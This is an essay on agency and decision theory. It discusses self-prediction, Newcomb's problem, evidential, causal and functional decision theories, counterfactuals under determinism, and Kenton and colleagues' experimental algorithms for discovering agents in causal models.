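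The chicken rule stops the agent from proving too much about itself, but people don't seem to need it. Someone who *knows* she will take the $10 can still see that the other bill is worth $5. Even if she thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5, she would still rank it below the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand. An intervention gives the right answer here, but it assumes that someone has already separated the agent's action from the rest of the universe, which they say is most of the task.

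### Can a deliberator predict what it will do?

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn exclude self-prediction from deliberation. Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model shouldn't include probabilities for the agent's own acts, and Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction.

Levi starts from the premise that principles of rational choice serve to narrow a set of options to the acceptable ones. Suppose the woman is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out that taking the bus is the rational choice. Then she no longer regards walking as possible, so the principles have no option left to rule out.

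Levi and Spohn also appeal to betting. Someone who thinks a horse has a 0.5 chance of winning should pay up to £5 for a ticket that is worth £10 if it wins. But the woman might happily pay £6 for a ticket that is worth £10 if *she walks to campus*, even if she thought a minute ago that she was equally likely to walk or take the bus, because she can walk and make £4. The price she'll pay shows what she is willing to do, not how likely she thought she was to walk.

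The decision theorist James Joyce replied in 2002 that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs. He agrees that a person's beliefs about what she will do don't justify doing it, but he thinks they help to cause it, because she can't decide on the bus without coming to believe that she has decided on it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for Levi and Spohn's view and defends assigning probabilities to one's options while deliberating.

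It would be odd if the woman lost all such beliefs whenever she started to deliberate. If she has taken the bus on nine of the last ten wet mornings, her neighbour can use this to predict what she'll do, and it's hard to see why she can't do the same. She may even need to predict her choice, for instance to judge whether she'll be home if a parcel arrives at ten.

Levi's argument is strongest against a deliberator being certain of what she will choose. If the woman assigns a probability of 0.9 to taking the bus, walking is still possible, and she can still compare the two. But the 0.9 shouldn't affect how good she thinks each option is. It won't if she represents her choice as an intervention, because the expected utility of walking then doesn't include her probability of walking.

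J. David Velleman thinks a decision is a kind of prediction, because an intention is a belief about what one will do that makes itself true. A woman choosing between walking and taking the bus would be right whichever she believed she'll do, so her evidence doesn't force her to believe one rather than the other. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, and he suggests that people mistake it for freedom from causes.

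In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's proof that the $10 bill would get it nothing makes its own conclusion true but leads to the worse choice, so it isn't enough for a belief to make itself true. When several beliefs would each come true if the agent held them, something other than their truth has to select among them. For Velleman, the person's desires do this, including her desire to make sense of what she does. On the deliberative account, the agent selects by comparing predicted effects.

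In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues modify AIXI so that it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. The agent is uncertain about itself, so unlike Ortega and Braun's robot, it can learn something from what it does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this lets it reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, and cooperate with them where a standard agent wouldn't.

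### How much of itself must an agent represent?

The robot in the corridor needs only a minimal self-model, one that represents which variable it sets and what depends on it. Slepnev's agent has a much richer self-model, since it can read the code that produces its decisions. McCarthy (2000) draws a related distinction between having choices and being conscious of having them, and holds that free will comes in different degrees and kinds.

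On the deliberative account, a minimal self-model is enough for agency. A chess program can list its legal moves, predict where each leads and play the best one without representing how its search works. But if it didn't represent which pieces it could move, it would have no options to compare. A minimal self-model can be false, as it is for the child with the game in autoplay mode. He has options, predictions and preferences, but he is wrong about which variable he sets.

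A richer self-model becomes useful when something the agent cares about depends on how it makes decisions. The applicant for the security job needs one because the interviewer is judging what kind of person he is. People also need one to plan around their own future choices. Suppose the woman wants to walk to campus tomorrow, which means getting up at seven, but she knows she usually turns off her alarm and goes back to sleep. If she treats getting up as something she can decide tonight, she will plan to walk and then miss her lecture. She does better to predict what she will do at seven and put the alarm on the other side of the room.

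## Which effects a choice can select among

When the woman plans around her alarm, she uses what she knows about herself to predict what she will do. Other people can also predict her choices from what they know about her, and their predictions may affect what she gets. An outcome can then be correlated with her choice without being a downstream effect of it. The deliberative account defines agents by their selection among effects, so its defenders have to decide whether such outcomes count among those effects.

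### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the standard example in 1969. A player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes (*two-boxing*) or only the opaque one (*one-boxing*). Yesterday a predictor that is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box.

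An *evidential decision theorist* values each option by what she would expect to get if she learned that she had taken it. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected values are

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000,

and she takes one box.

A *causal decision theorist* takes both boxes, because the predictor acted yesterday and nothing the player does today can change what is in them. If q is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. If the player notices that she is inclined to one-box, she should raise q, but this increases both values by the same amount.

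One-boxers nearly always leave as millionaires and two-boxers hardly ever do, which is the obvious objection to two-boxing. The causal theorist replies that this compares people who faced different boxes. Two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers who faced the same box, getting $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it was full and $1,000 instead of nothing if it was empty. One-boxers are richer on average only because the predictor gives them nearly all the full boxes. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend two-boxing and treat the one-boxers' wealth as a red herring.

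On this view the predictor rewards irrational people, like an examiner who gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher answers that a candidate in such an exam doesn't know about the marking, whereas the player knows how the predictor works and can take that into account. The causal theorist can agree that this knowledge would have been useful before the predictor sealed the box, when the player could still have committed herself to one-boxing, but thinks it is useless afterwards.

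The evidential and causal calculations agree in most ordinary decisions. The woman's bus rides are correlated with rain, but once she has taken the forecast into account, she learns nothing more about the weather from her choice.

### Setting the act or setting the rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show where these calculations differ by adding mechanism variables, the variables that stand for rules, to the causal graph. Let D be the player's decision, P the prediction and U her winnings. Let R be her *decision rule*, the mechanism variable for D. Leaving out a variable for how the predictor works, the graph has two paths:

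R → D → U and R → P → U.

Her rule produces her decision, and the predictor bases its prediction on her rule. There is no arrow between D and P.

The evidential theorist calculates E[U | D = d], her expected winnings given that she *observes* the decision d. Observing D gives her evidence about R, and through R about P, so the million counts in favour of one-boxing. The causal theorist calculates E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" marks an intervention. The intervention cuts the arrow from R to D, so D no longer carries information about P.

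*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, provides another way to calculate expected utility. Its slogan is to choose how you would like every instance of your decision procedure to behave. MacDermott and colleagues represent this as E[U | do(R = r)], where the intervention sets the agent's decision rule R to r. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends causally on R, so setting the rule to one-boxing makes it likely that the million is in the box.

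Evidential and functional theorists disagree when both boxes are clear and the predictor fills the larger box if and only if it predicts that the player would take that box alone on seeing it full. Once the player sees the million, her choice is no longer evidence about the box's contents, so the evidential theorist, like the causal theorist, takes both boxes. The functional theorist selects a rule without first updating on what she sees, and the best rule is to take only the larger box if it is full. People with that rule win 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average, since they can still take the $1,000 when the larger box is empty. Those who would take both boxes win $11,000 on average, because they rarely see a full box.

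Drescher also takes the single box in this case. He says that if he took both, the box wouldn't contain the million, even though he can see that it does. He admits that this is shockingly counterintuitive. A causal theorist would add that he is giving up $1,000 to secure a million he already has.

Causal theorists could avoid some of these losses by choosing rules instead of acts, but they would still disagree with functional theorists about copies. Suppose two players run on identical source code, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. In the version of this game in Drescher's talk, they get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets a dollar more by defecting. But the twins will do the same thing, so each will get $99 if they cooperate and only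 $1 if they defect.

An intervention on a player's rule could change what her code does on her own machine, which wouldn't affect her twin. Or it could change what the code does wherever it runs, which would change her twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the dependence in the second case *logical*. Functional decision theory requires this kind of dependence.

| Way of choosing | Newcomb's problem | Clear boxes, million visible | Twins |
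|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential: observe the act | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal: set the act | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Causal: set the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional: set the rule wherever it runs | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The player also needs a way to learn what her options would lead to. An evidential theorist can watch similar players and record what they choose and what they win. A causal theorist can run a randomised trial, as long as the predictor can't foresee which option each player will get. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to find out what a logical intervention would do. A deliberating part that relied on such interventions would predict from a model it had no known way to test.

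The deliberative account does better to define agents by what they *expect* to follow from their options than by the downstream effects of their acts. Counting only downstream effects would imply that an evidential one-boxer isn't selecting by effects, which seems too strict. She represents both options, predicts what she would win with each, compares them and acts on the result. She also relies on an ordinary effect, because she gets the money only by taking the box. The account does better to leave the choice between these calculations to theories of rationality. Someone with mistaken expectations is still an agent, just as the woman was when she used yesterday's forecast.

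### Raising a hand to choose the past

Drescher thinks that people can sometimes choose things that they can't cause. He assumes a deterministic universe and defines a property P. A total state of the universe has P if that state and the laws together imply that Drescher's right hand will be raised a billion years later. Suppose he would like the universe to have had P a billion years ago. If he raises his right hand now, then it did. If he would rather it had lacked P, he can keep his hand down.

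He claims to have exactly as much choice about P as about his hand, but not to change the past or cause anything in it. Keeping his hand down because the past can't be changed would be the same mistake as doing nothing because the future is already determined.

A sceptic can say that this is a trick of description. If someone raises his hand today, it was true yesterday that he would, and nobody thinks that making this true is a remarkable power. Drescher could reply that P is also a physical property of an ancient arrangement of particles. In principle, one could specify every arrangement that has P without mentioning hands, and a person who wanted the ancient arrangement to have P would still get his wish by raising his hand.

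Drescher uses the hand-raising example to argue for one-boxing. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the player's surroundings and simulates what she will do. If she one-boxes, the earlier state must have been one that leads to one-boxing, and the predictor would have found this in its snapshot and filled the box. But if Drescher raises his hand, the laws *guarantee* that the past state had P, whereas a predictor that is right 99% of the time sometimes leaves a one-boxer with an empty box without violating those laws. A causal theorist could therefore accept what Drescher says about his hand and still take both boxes.

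### What would have been different

Determinism also causes trouble for the causal theorist. If the woman takes the bus in a deterministic world, the laws and the initial state of the universe together guarantee that she does. So if she had walked, either something would have broken a law or the universe would have started differently. David Lewis thought that a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have occurred shortly before her choice. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and says that the past would have differed in microscopic ways all the way back. It seems that she could not bring about either difference by walking.

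Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, adapts examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to show how this can lead causal theorists into bad bets. Suppose the woman is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. She must take one of two bets:

- The $10 bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one.
- The $11 bet pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one.

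She should obviously take the $10 bet. But suppose Lewis is right that there would have been a miracle if she had chosen differently. If she takes the $10 bet, she gets $10 but would have got $11 from the $11 bet. If she takes the $11 bet, she gets $1 but would have got nothing from the $10 bet. Either way, the $11 bet pays $1 more. Dorr's view leads to the same problem if the bets are about the initial state of the universe.

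Gallow's solution is to hold fixed everything that a choice doesn't causally influence. Her choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle or how the universe began. So if she had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and it is also true that the universe would have begun in the same way. She should therefore take the $10 bet in both versions.

If the initial state is the same and no miracle violates the laws, her choice must also be the same. Gallow avoids a contradiction by denying that the two statements can be combined. In his theory, a causal model is correct only if its variables can be set independently of one another, so a model can include her choice and the laws, or her choice and the initial state, but not all three.

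As a result, his theory gives no answer for a bet that there are no miracles *and* that the universe began in a particular way. Gallow thinks it is unclear what she should do in that case. He also denies that she must lack control over the combination if she lacks control over each part. Suppose she has a coin in her pocket that she could flip but doesn't. She can't control whether it lands heads or whether it lands tails, but she can control whether it lands on one of them, by flipping it or not.

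Sandgren and Williamson accept the ordinary statements about what would have happened but hold that some of them are irrelevant to choice. In their example, Simone can bet on a claim about the past that she thinks is 0.99 likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the claim is true, the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. An ordinary causal calculation favours betting by 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though she can't win without breaking one of those laws.

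Sandgren and Williamson propose crossing out any outcome that the agent knows would require a violation of the laws, adjusting the remaining probabilities, and then doing the causal calculation as usual. Betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so Simone refuses. The player in Newcomb's problem still takes both boxes, since a 99% predictor can be wrong without a violation. But if she knew that the laws made a wrong prediction impossible, she would take only one box under the same rule. Her choice would then depend on whether she was certain or only nearly certain that the prediction was right. Sandgren and Williamson discuss whether very high confidence should be enough to cross out an outcome, but leave the question open.

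James Joyce argues that cases like Simone's aren't genuine decisions, because each possible state of the world already settles what the agent does. Sandgren and Williamson reply that people in such cases can still need different advice. Suppose a risky bet wins $200 after some histories and loses $100 after others, and the laws lead people to take it after any of these. After the remaining histories, the laws lead people to take another bet, which wins $100. Someone who is nearly certain of a history in which the risky bet wins should take it, but someone nearly certain of a history in which it loses should not. If these weren't decisions, no such advice would apply to either person.

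McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, argues that what we hold fixed depends on the question at issue. When we are discussing modern armies, we can say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, but when we are discussing his own equipment, we should say he would have used catapults. For a decision, the question is what combines with the agent's options to cause the outcomes. The answer must be causally independent of her choice and compatible with every option. In Newcomb's problem the question is whether the million is in the box, so the agent should take both boxes. If she is instead betting on whether some law is true, she should hold the law fixed and bet on it.

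One of Ahmed's bets is a harder case. Let H be a claim about the distant past. A modest bet wins $1 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false, while a generous bet wins $10 if H is true and loses $1 if it is false. The generous bet is better whether or not H is true. But the player is nearly certain of a set of laws under which the past leads her to take the modest bet if H is true and the generous bet if H is false. So if she takes the generous bet, she will almost certainly lose $1.

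She should take the generous bet if she holds the past fixed, and the modest bet if she holds the laws fixed. She can't hold both fixed, because one of her options would then be impossible. McNamara concludes that there is no definite fact about what the other bet would have paid. He merges the two questions into one, holding nothing fixed. On his theory, as on evidential decision theory, she should then take the modest bet.

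Not every causal theorist agrees. Adam Elga argues that someone who two-boxes because the prediction is in the past is under pressure to take the generous bet for the same reason. The best reply is that the player can two-box and find a million dollars without breaking any law of nature, whereas the generous bet can pay $10 only if the laws she believes in are false.

### Can causation explain agency if agency explains causation?

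Gallow and McNamara both need to know what a choice causally influences before they can say what would have followed from it. The deliberative account also relies on causation, since the agent predicts effects and her comparison must cause her action. The account would therefore be circular if causation had to be explained by agency.

Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, explains why philosophers look outside physics for an account of causation. Fundamental physical laws relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at other times, and in the relevant respects they work equally well in both directions of time. When one billiard ball hits another, the first ball's motion alone doesn't guarantee where the second goes, because a third ball might hit the second too. Bertrand Russell argued from such facts in 1912–13 that causes have no place in fundamental science.

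In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that an event A causes an event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argued that people learn what "bringing about" means from the experience of acting, before they have a general concept of causation, so the definition isn't circular even though "bringing about" sounds like another word for causing. They compared causation to colour. We can explain redness as looking red to normal observers, because a child can learn what looks red from examples without a theory of redness.

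James Woodward objected that an agent's free act isn't necessarily the right kind of test for causation. Suppose a doctor freely gives her patients a useless pill, and they recover because her attention cheers them up. Giving the pill is an effective way for her to bring about their recovery, but the pill doesn't cause it. To exclude this case, we have to require that her act affect recovery only through the pill, which is itself a causal condition.

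Woodward also asked about causes that nobody can control, such as the friction between continental plates that leads to an earthquake. Menzies and Price had answered that people can manipulate models that resemble the plates in the relevant respects. But we can't easily say which respects are relevant without already knowing what causes earthquakes. Price has since replied that his view is closer to Woodward's than Woodward supposed. He focuses more on explaining why creatures that deliberate come to think in causal terms, and that explanation doesn't require defining causation without causal words.

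Woodward's own definition avoids the circle because it relies on interventions, which need no agents. Fernandes thinks it leaves something out, because Woodward says causal knowledge is useful for controlling things but defines control by interventions too. She calls this "too small a circle to be explanatory". She also complains that Woodward and Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, stipulate rather than show that human decisions meet the conditions for an intervention. This matters for a deliberator that represents its own choice as an intervention.

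Fernandes starts from what deliberators need to know. On her account, A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. For example, Tamsin's taking her umbrella causes her to stay dry if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry would be good evidence that she will. This explains why people care about causes, since causal knowledge helps them make decisions that are evidence of the outcomes they want.

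Fernandes's account is compatible with several views about what causation is, including the view that nothing more basic explains it. She doesn't claim that causal relations are made of evidence or deliberation, so a defender of the deliberative account can accept her explanation of why causes matter and still describe deliberators as parts of the causal order. The comparison with colour suggests a similar answer to Menzies and Price. People may learn the word "red" from how things look and later use optics to explain how eyes work. In the same way, they may learn about causes by acting and later use causal models to explain how agents act.

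The circle would be a problem only for someone who defined causation in terms of agency and also defined agency in terms of causation. Someone who accepts Menzies and Price's definition of causation would therefore have to explain agency without mentioning effects. She could try saying that an agent selects actions by what its decisions are evidence for. But she would also need to explain, without using the word "cause", what counts as acting on a comparison.

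Fernandes uses her account to explain why people can control the future but not the past. She argues that when agents deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for any past outcome they might seek, so causes don't come after their effects. She traces this to differences between the evidence we have about the past and about the future, and to the increase of entropy (roughly, disorder) towards the future.

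A simple case suggests which effects a choice can select among. Suppose Tamsin usually takes her umbrella the day after a storm because it is still by the door. Her taking it is correlated with rain the day before. But she can already see the umbrella by the door, so her decision gives her no further evidence about yesterday's weather. And if she began taking it to make it have rained yesterday, she would also take it after dry days, and the correlation would disappear. The correlation between taking the umbrella and staying dry remains when she takes it to stay dry.

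Drescher's property P doesn't fit this pattern, because he can raise his hand for the sake of P and P will still have held. Fernandes can probably exclude it, since she requires that the act, the decision and the outcome be independent of one another, and he defines P by what his hand will do. Newcomb's predictor is harder to exclude, because its prediction is a separate event from the player's choice and remains 99% accurate even when people one-box for the sake of the million. The player's one-boxing would then seem to be good evidence of a past outcome that she seeks. Fernandes would have to say that the player isn't deliberating properly if she uses this evidence, or else conclude that one-boxing *causes* the million to be there.

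## Testing whether behaviour depends on its effects

If Tamsin takes her umbrella because it keeps her dry, she should leave it at home once it no longer does. A friend could check this by cutting holes in the umbrella and telling her. If she still takes it whenever the forecast is bad, she probably has some other reason.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on experiments like this one. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider.

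An earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, relies on what a system actually does. It counts something as an agent if an observer can describe its behaviour more briefly by stating a goal. Kenton and colleagues point out that this fails for behaviour as simple as always turning right, because stating a goal can't shorten the description. Orseau's definition may also count the rock as an agent, since the rock blocks the pipe perfectly. Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what a system *would* do, so applying it requires experiments.

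### Changes that a mouse can adapt to

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it may slip the opposite way. One of the end squares contains cheese. The model has three ordinary variables, in the graph D → X → U:

- D, the decision: the mouse tries to go left or right.
- X, the position: it ends up on the left or on the right.
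- U, the utility: 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

D, X and U each have a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for D is the mouse's policy. For X it is the *slip rule*, the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it tried for. For U it is the *cheese rule*, the probability q that the cheese is on the right.

Researchers who use causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For instance, some countries are higher than others, but physics makes temperature depend on altitude in the same way in all of them. Agents are an exception. If an experimenter changes the slip rule or the cheese rule, the mouse may change its policy, so the graph needs arrows from those mechanism variables to the policy.

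The mouse can adapt only if it can find out about the change. Suppose it does the task hundreds of times and learns from each run. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in every run, the mouse can learn to go left. But if he moves the cheese there for a single run after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse will go right and miss it. The first change is an intervention on a mechanism variable, and the second is on an ordinary variable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced the terms *pre-policy* and *post-policy* for these interventions, because agents select their policies after the first kind and before the second.

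Only pre-policy interventions can reveal why an agent behaves as it does. If her friend cuts the holes in secret, Tamsin will take the umbrella and get wet, and the friend will learn nothing about her reasons. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this condition explicit by defining agents as systems that would adapt if they were *aware* that their decisions had different effects. With several agents, some may know about a change that others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows for this by letting each agent respond only to interventions it can see.

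### Left or right?

In Kenton and colleagues' example, p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it tries to go left, the probability is

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

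Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 here. The mouse should go right when this product is positive and left when it is negative.

| p (stays on course) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it tries right | Cheese if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
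| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

Moving the cheese reverses the best choice, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. Doing both leaves the best choice unchanged. In the last row, the cheese's location is less predictable, but the mouse should still go right. An experimenter who tried only q = 0.9 and q = 0.6 might therefore conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is. Testing that requires a change large enough to alter the best choice.

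### Separating a goal from a means

The mouse adapts to the slip rule as well as the cheese rule, but it presumably cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter can check this by giving it cheese in a random half of the runs, wherever it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese would then have no reason to adapt to the ice. If it still adapted to reach the right-hand square, it would seem to value being there for its own sake.

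Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is no similar link to cut for U. The mouse's policy still depends on the cheese rule, which suggests that cheese is its goal.

The experimenter also has to check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice leads to. To do this, he can pick the mouse up after each choice and put it in one of the end squares at random. The mouse's choice then no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it should stop adapting when he moves the cheese.

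This check excludes some things that only appear to pursue a goal. Suppose we replace the mouse with a marble and make the cheese heavy enough to tilt the floor. The marble rolls to whichever side the cheese is on. But it would still roll towards the cheese if the experimenter picked the marble up after each roll and put it somewhere at random, because it responds to the cheese's weight regardless of what its rolling leads to.

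Kenton and colleagues combine the two checks in the definition of a *terminal edge*. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's after an experimenter has removed W's effects on everything directly downstream of it, and
2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's once the experimenter has removed V's effects on everything directly downstream of *it*.

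The arrow from the cheese rule to the mouse's policy meets both conditions. The arrow from the slip rule to the mouse's policy fails the first, and the arrow from the cheese rule to the marble's direction fails the second.

### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into two algorithms. The first finds the causal graph by experiment. For each ordered pair of variables, it varies one while holding all the others except the second fixed. If the second variable changes under at least one setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow to it from the first. The mouse model has six variables, including the mechanisms, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible arrows to test, each with many settings of the other four variables. The algorithm then applies the two conditions to every arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

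An experimenter can't observe a mouse's policy directly and has to estimate it by watching many runs after the mouse has finished learning. A perfectly accurate estimate would take infinitely many runs.

The second algorithm needs no further experiments. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. In the mouse model, the only terminal arrow goes from the cheese rule to the policy. The algorithm therefore finds one agent, whose decision is which way to go and whose goal is the cheese. It treats the mouse's position as an ordinary variable. If a system has no terminal arrows, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

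### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms identify every agent, decision and goal correctly under five assumptions:

1. Causal paths from decisions to goals connect all of an agent's decisions and goals to one another, and don't connect them to any other agent's. Each agent has at least one decision and one goal.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent plays a best response, which means that it maximises its expected utility given the other agents' policies.
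3. If several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

To see how the proof works, suppose the experimenter removes the ice and always puts the cheese on the right, as assumption 5 allows. By assumption 2, the mouse goes right. If he then always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left, so there is an arrow from the cheese rule to the mouse's policy. When he cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, going left and going right become equally good. By assumption 3, the mouse then makes the same choice wherever he puts the cheese, so the arrow is terminal.

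Kenton and colleagues say the first assumption is the one that excludes interesting cases, and they regard the others as more benign. That seems right if we already know that a system consists of ideal players. But if we are trying to find out whether an unfamiliar system contains an agent, assumptions 2, 4 and 5 matter more.

Real animals don't always play a best response. A mouse may take a long time to notice that one side is slightly better, or never notice. It may also break the third assumption, for example by wandering towards the cheese even when the experimenter will move the cheese at random. The algorithm would then not classify the mouse's choice as a decision.

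The fifth assumption is reasonable for a computer simulation, where a programmer can rewrite any rule. Outside a simulation, an experimenter can change how slippery a floor is but can't change the tastes of a firm's customers at will.

The fourth assumption, that terminal arrows never enter the mechanisms of ordinary variables, comes close to assuming what a sceptic would want proved. The proof relies on it to show that the algorithms never mistake an ordinary variable for a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments will find agents if agents are the only things that adapt in this way, but it doesn't show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent.

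The algorithms can detect a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the agent's goal or some step towards it, and this must matter enough to the agent to affect its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make at least one change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But under these conditions alone, the algorithms may also find agents that aren't there.

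### A footpath, a helper and a baker

People have worn a path across a field on their way to a gate. If the farmer moves the gate, people walk a different way and the path gradually moves too. If he starts driving everyone to the gate, the route of the path no longer affects whether they get there, and the grass grows back in the same way wherever he puts the gate.

The arrow from the gate's position to the path's route is therefore terminal, and the algorithms label the route as a decision whose goal is to get people to the gate. The walkers, not the path, do the selecting, but the model has no variables for them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what the algorithms label as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same is true of every test for agency.

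The algorithms can also miscount agents. If a robot's only goal is for the person it helps to get what she wants, the two share a goal. Terminal arrows then connect her decisions to the robot's, and the algorithms treat the person and the robot as one agent. This case violates the first assumption, and Kenton and colleagues hope that later versions will handle it.

The first assumption also fails when an agent's decision has no effect on its own goal. Suppose a baker decides each morning whether to use butter or margarine, and a customer decides, before tasting a cake, whether to buy it. Today's ingredients affect how much she enjoys the cake but not whether she buys it. The baker's *policy* still affects his takings, because customers learn which bakers use butter.

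The first algorithm holds the customer's policy fixed when it checks whether the baker's policy responds to how much he earns from a cake. Using butter then gains him nothing, so the algorithms identify only the customer as an agent. They miss the baker because he selects among the effects of his rule, and the algorithms detect only agents that select among the effects of each act.

### An actor and a critic

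Some machine learning systems have two parts, an *actor* that selects actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' model, an action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's goal is a high *predicted* reward, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction.

Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 2 and 5. The critic has learned to predict both rewards, so the actor takes the second action. The experimenter then changes how the actions affect the world, so that the rewards swap. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps taking the second action and now gets 2. If the experimenter lets the critic learn, its predictions change to 5 and 2, and the actor switches to the first action.

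The actor therefore adapts to the world only through the critic. The first algorithm draws arrows from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy and from the critic's policy to the actor's policy, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy. The second algorithm finds two agents, and neither has the reward as its goal.

The actor and critic in this system together clearly steer towards reward. But a standard method for analysing incentives gives the wrong result when applied to a plausible model, suggested earlier by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which only the critic is an agent. The result is that the system has no incentive to influence the world or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's prediction to its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms show that the model is missing an agent, so the method, which was designed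 for single agents, doesn't apply.

They add, without arguing for it, that a simpler model is also accurate, with one agent whose action affects the state and then the reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that this model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one, meaning that the two give the same results for every intervention that can be translated from the detailed model into the simple one. It also proves that the single agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility. A system can therefore adapt to an effect that isn't the goal of any of its parts.

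Jørgensen and colleagues also use simulations to study when a country behaves like a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function.

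When countries used the median vote, this method's error was 88.6% lower than that of predicting no change. The error was 95.0% lower under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, but 9.3% higher when a randomly selected citizen decided for the whole country. The citizens had goals under all three systems, but only the first two combined their votes so that the country behaved predictably as an agent.

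### How the future can influence the past

Kenton and colleagues connect their definition to Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past through a model of the future. In the mouse's graph, the arrows between ordinary variables run forwards in time, from the mouse's choice to its position to the cheese, while the arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the policy.

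A policy can depend on its effects without any signal travelling back in time. Kenton and colleagues show this with a learner that repeatedly chooses which lever to pull on a set of slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on which lever it pulled in the first and how much it won, which in turn depends on the machines' payout rule. All of these causal arrows run forwards in time. If we leave out the events of the first round, an arrow runs directly from the payout rule to the second policy. If we then use one policy variable and one payout rule variable for both rounds, the arrow seems to run backwards, from the rule that governs the winnings to the policy that leads to them.

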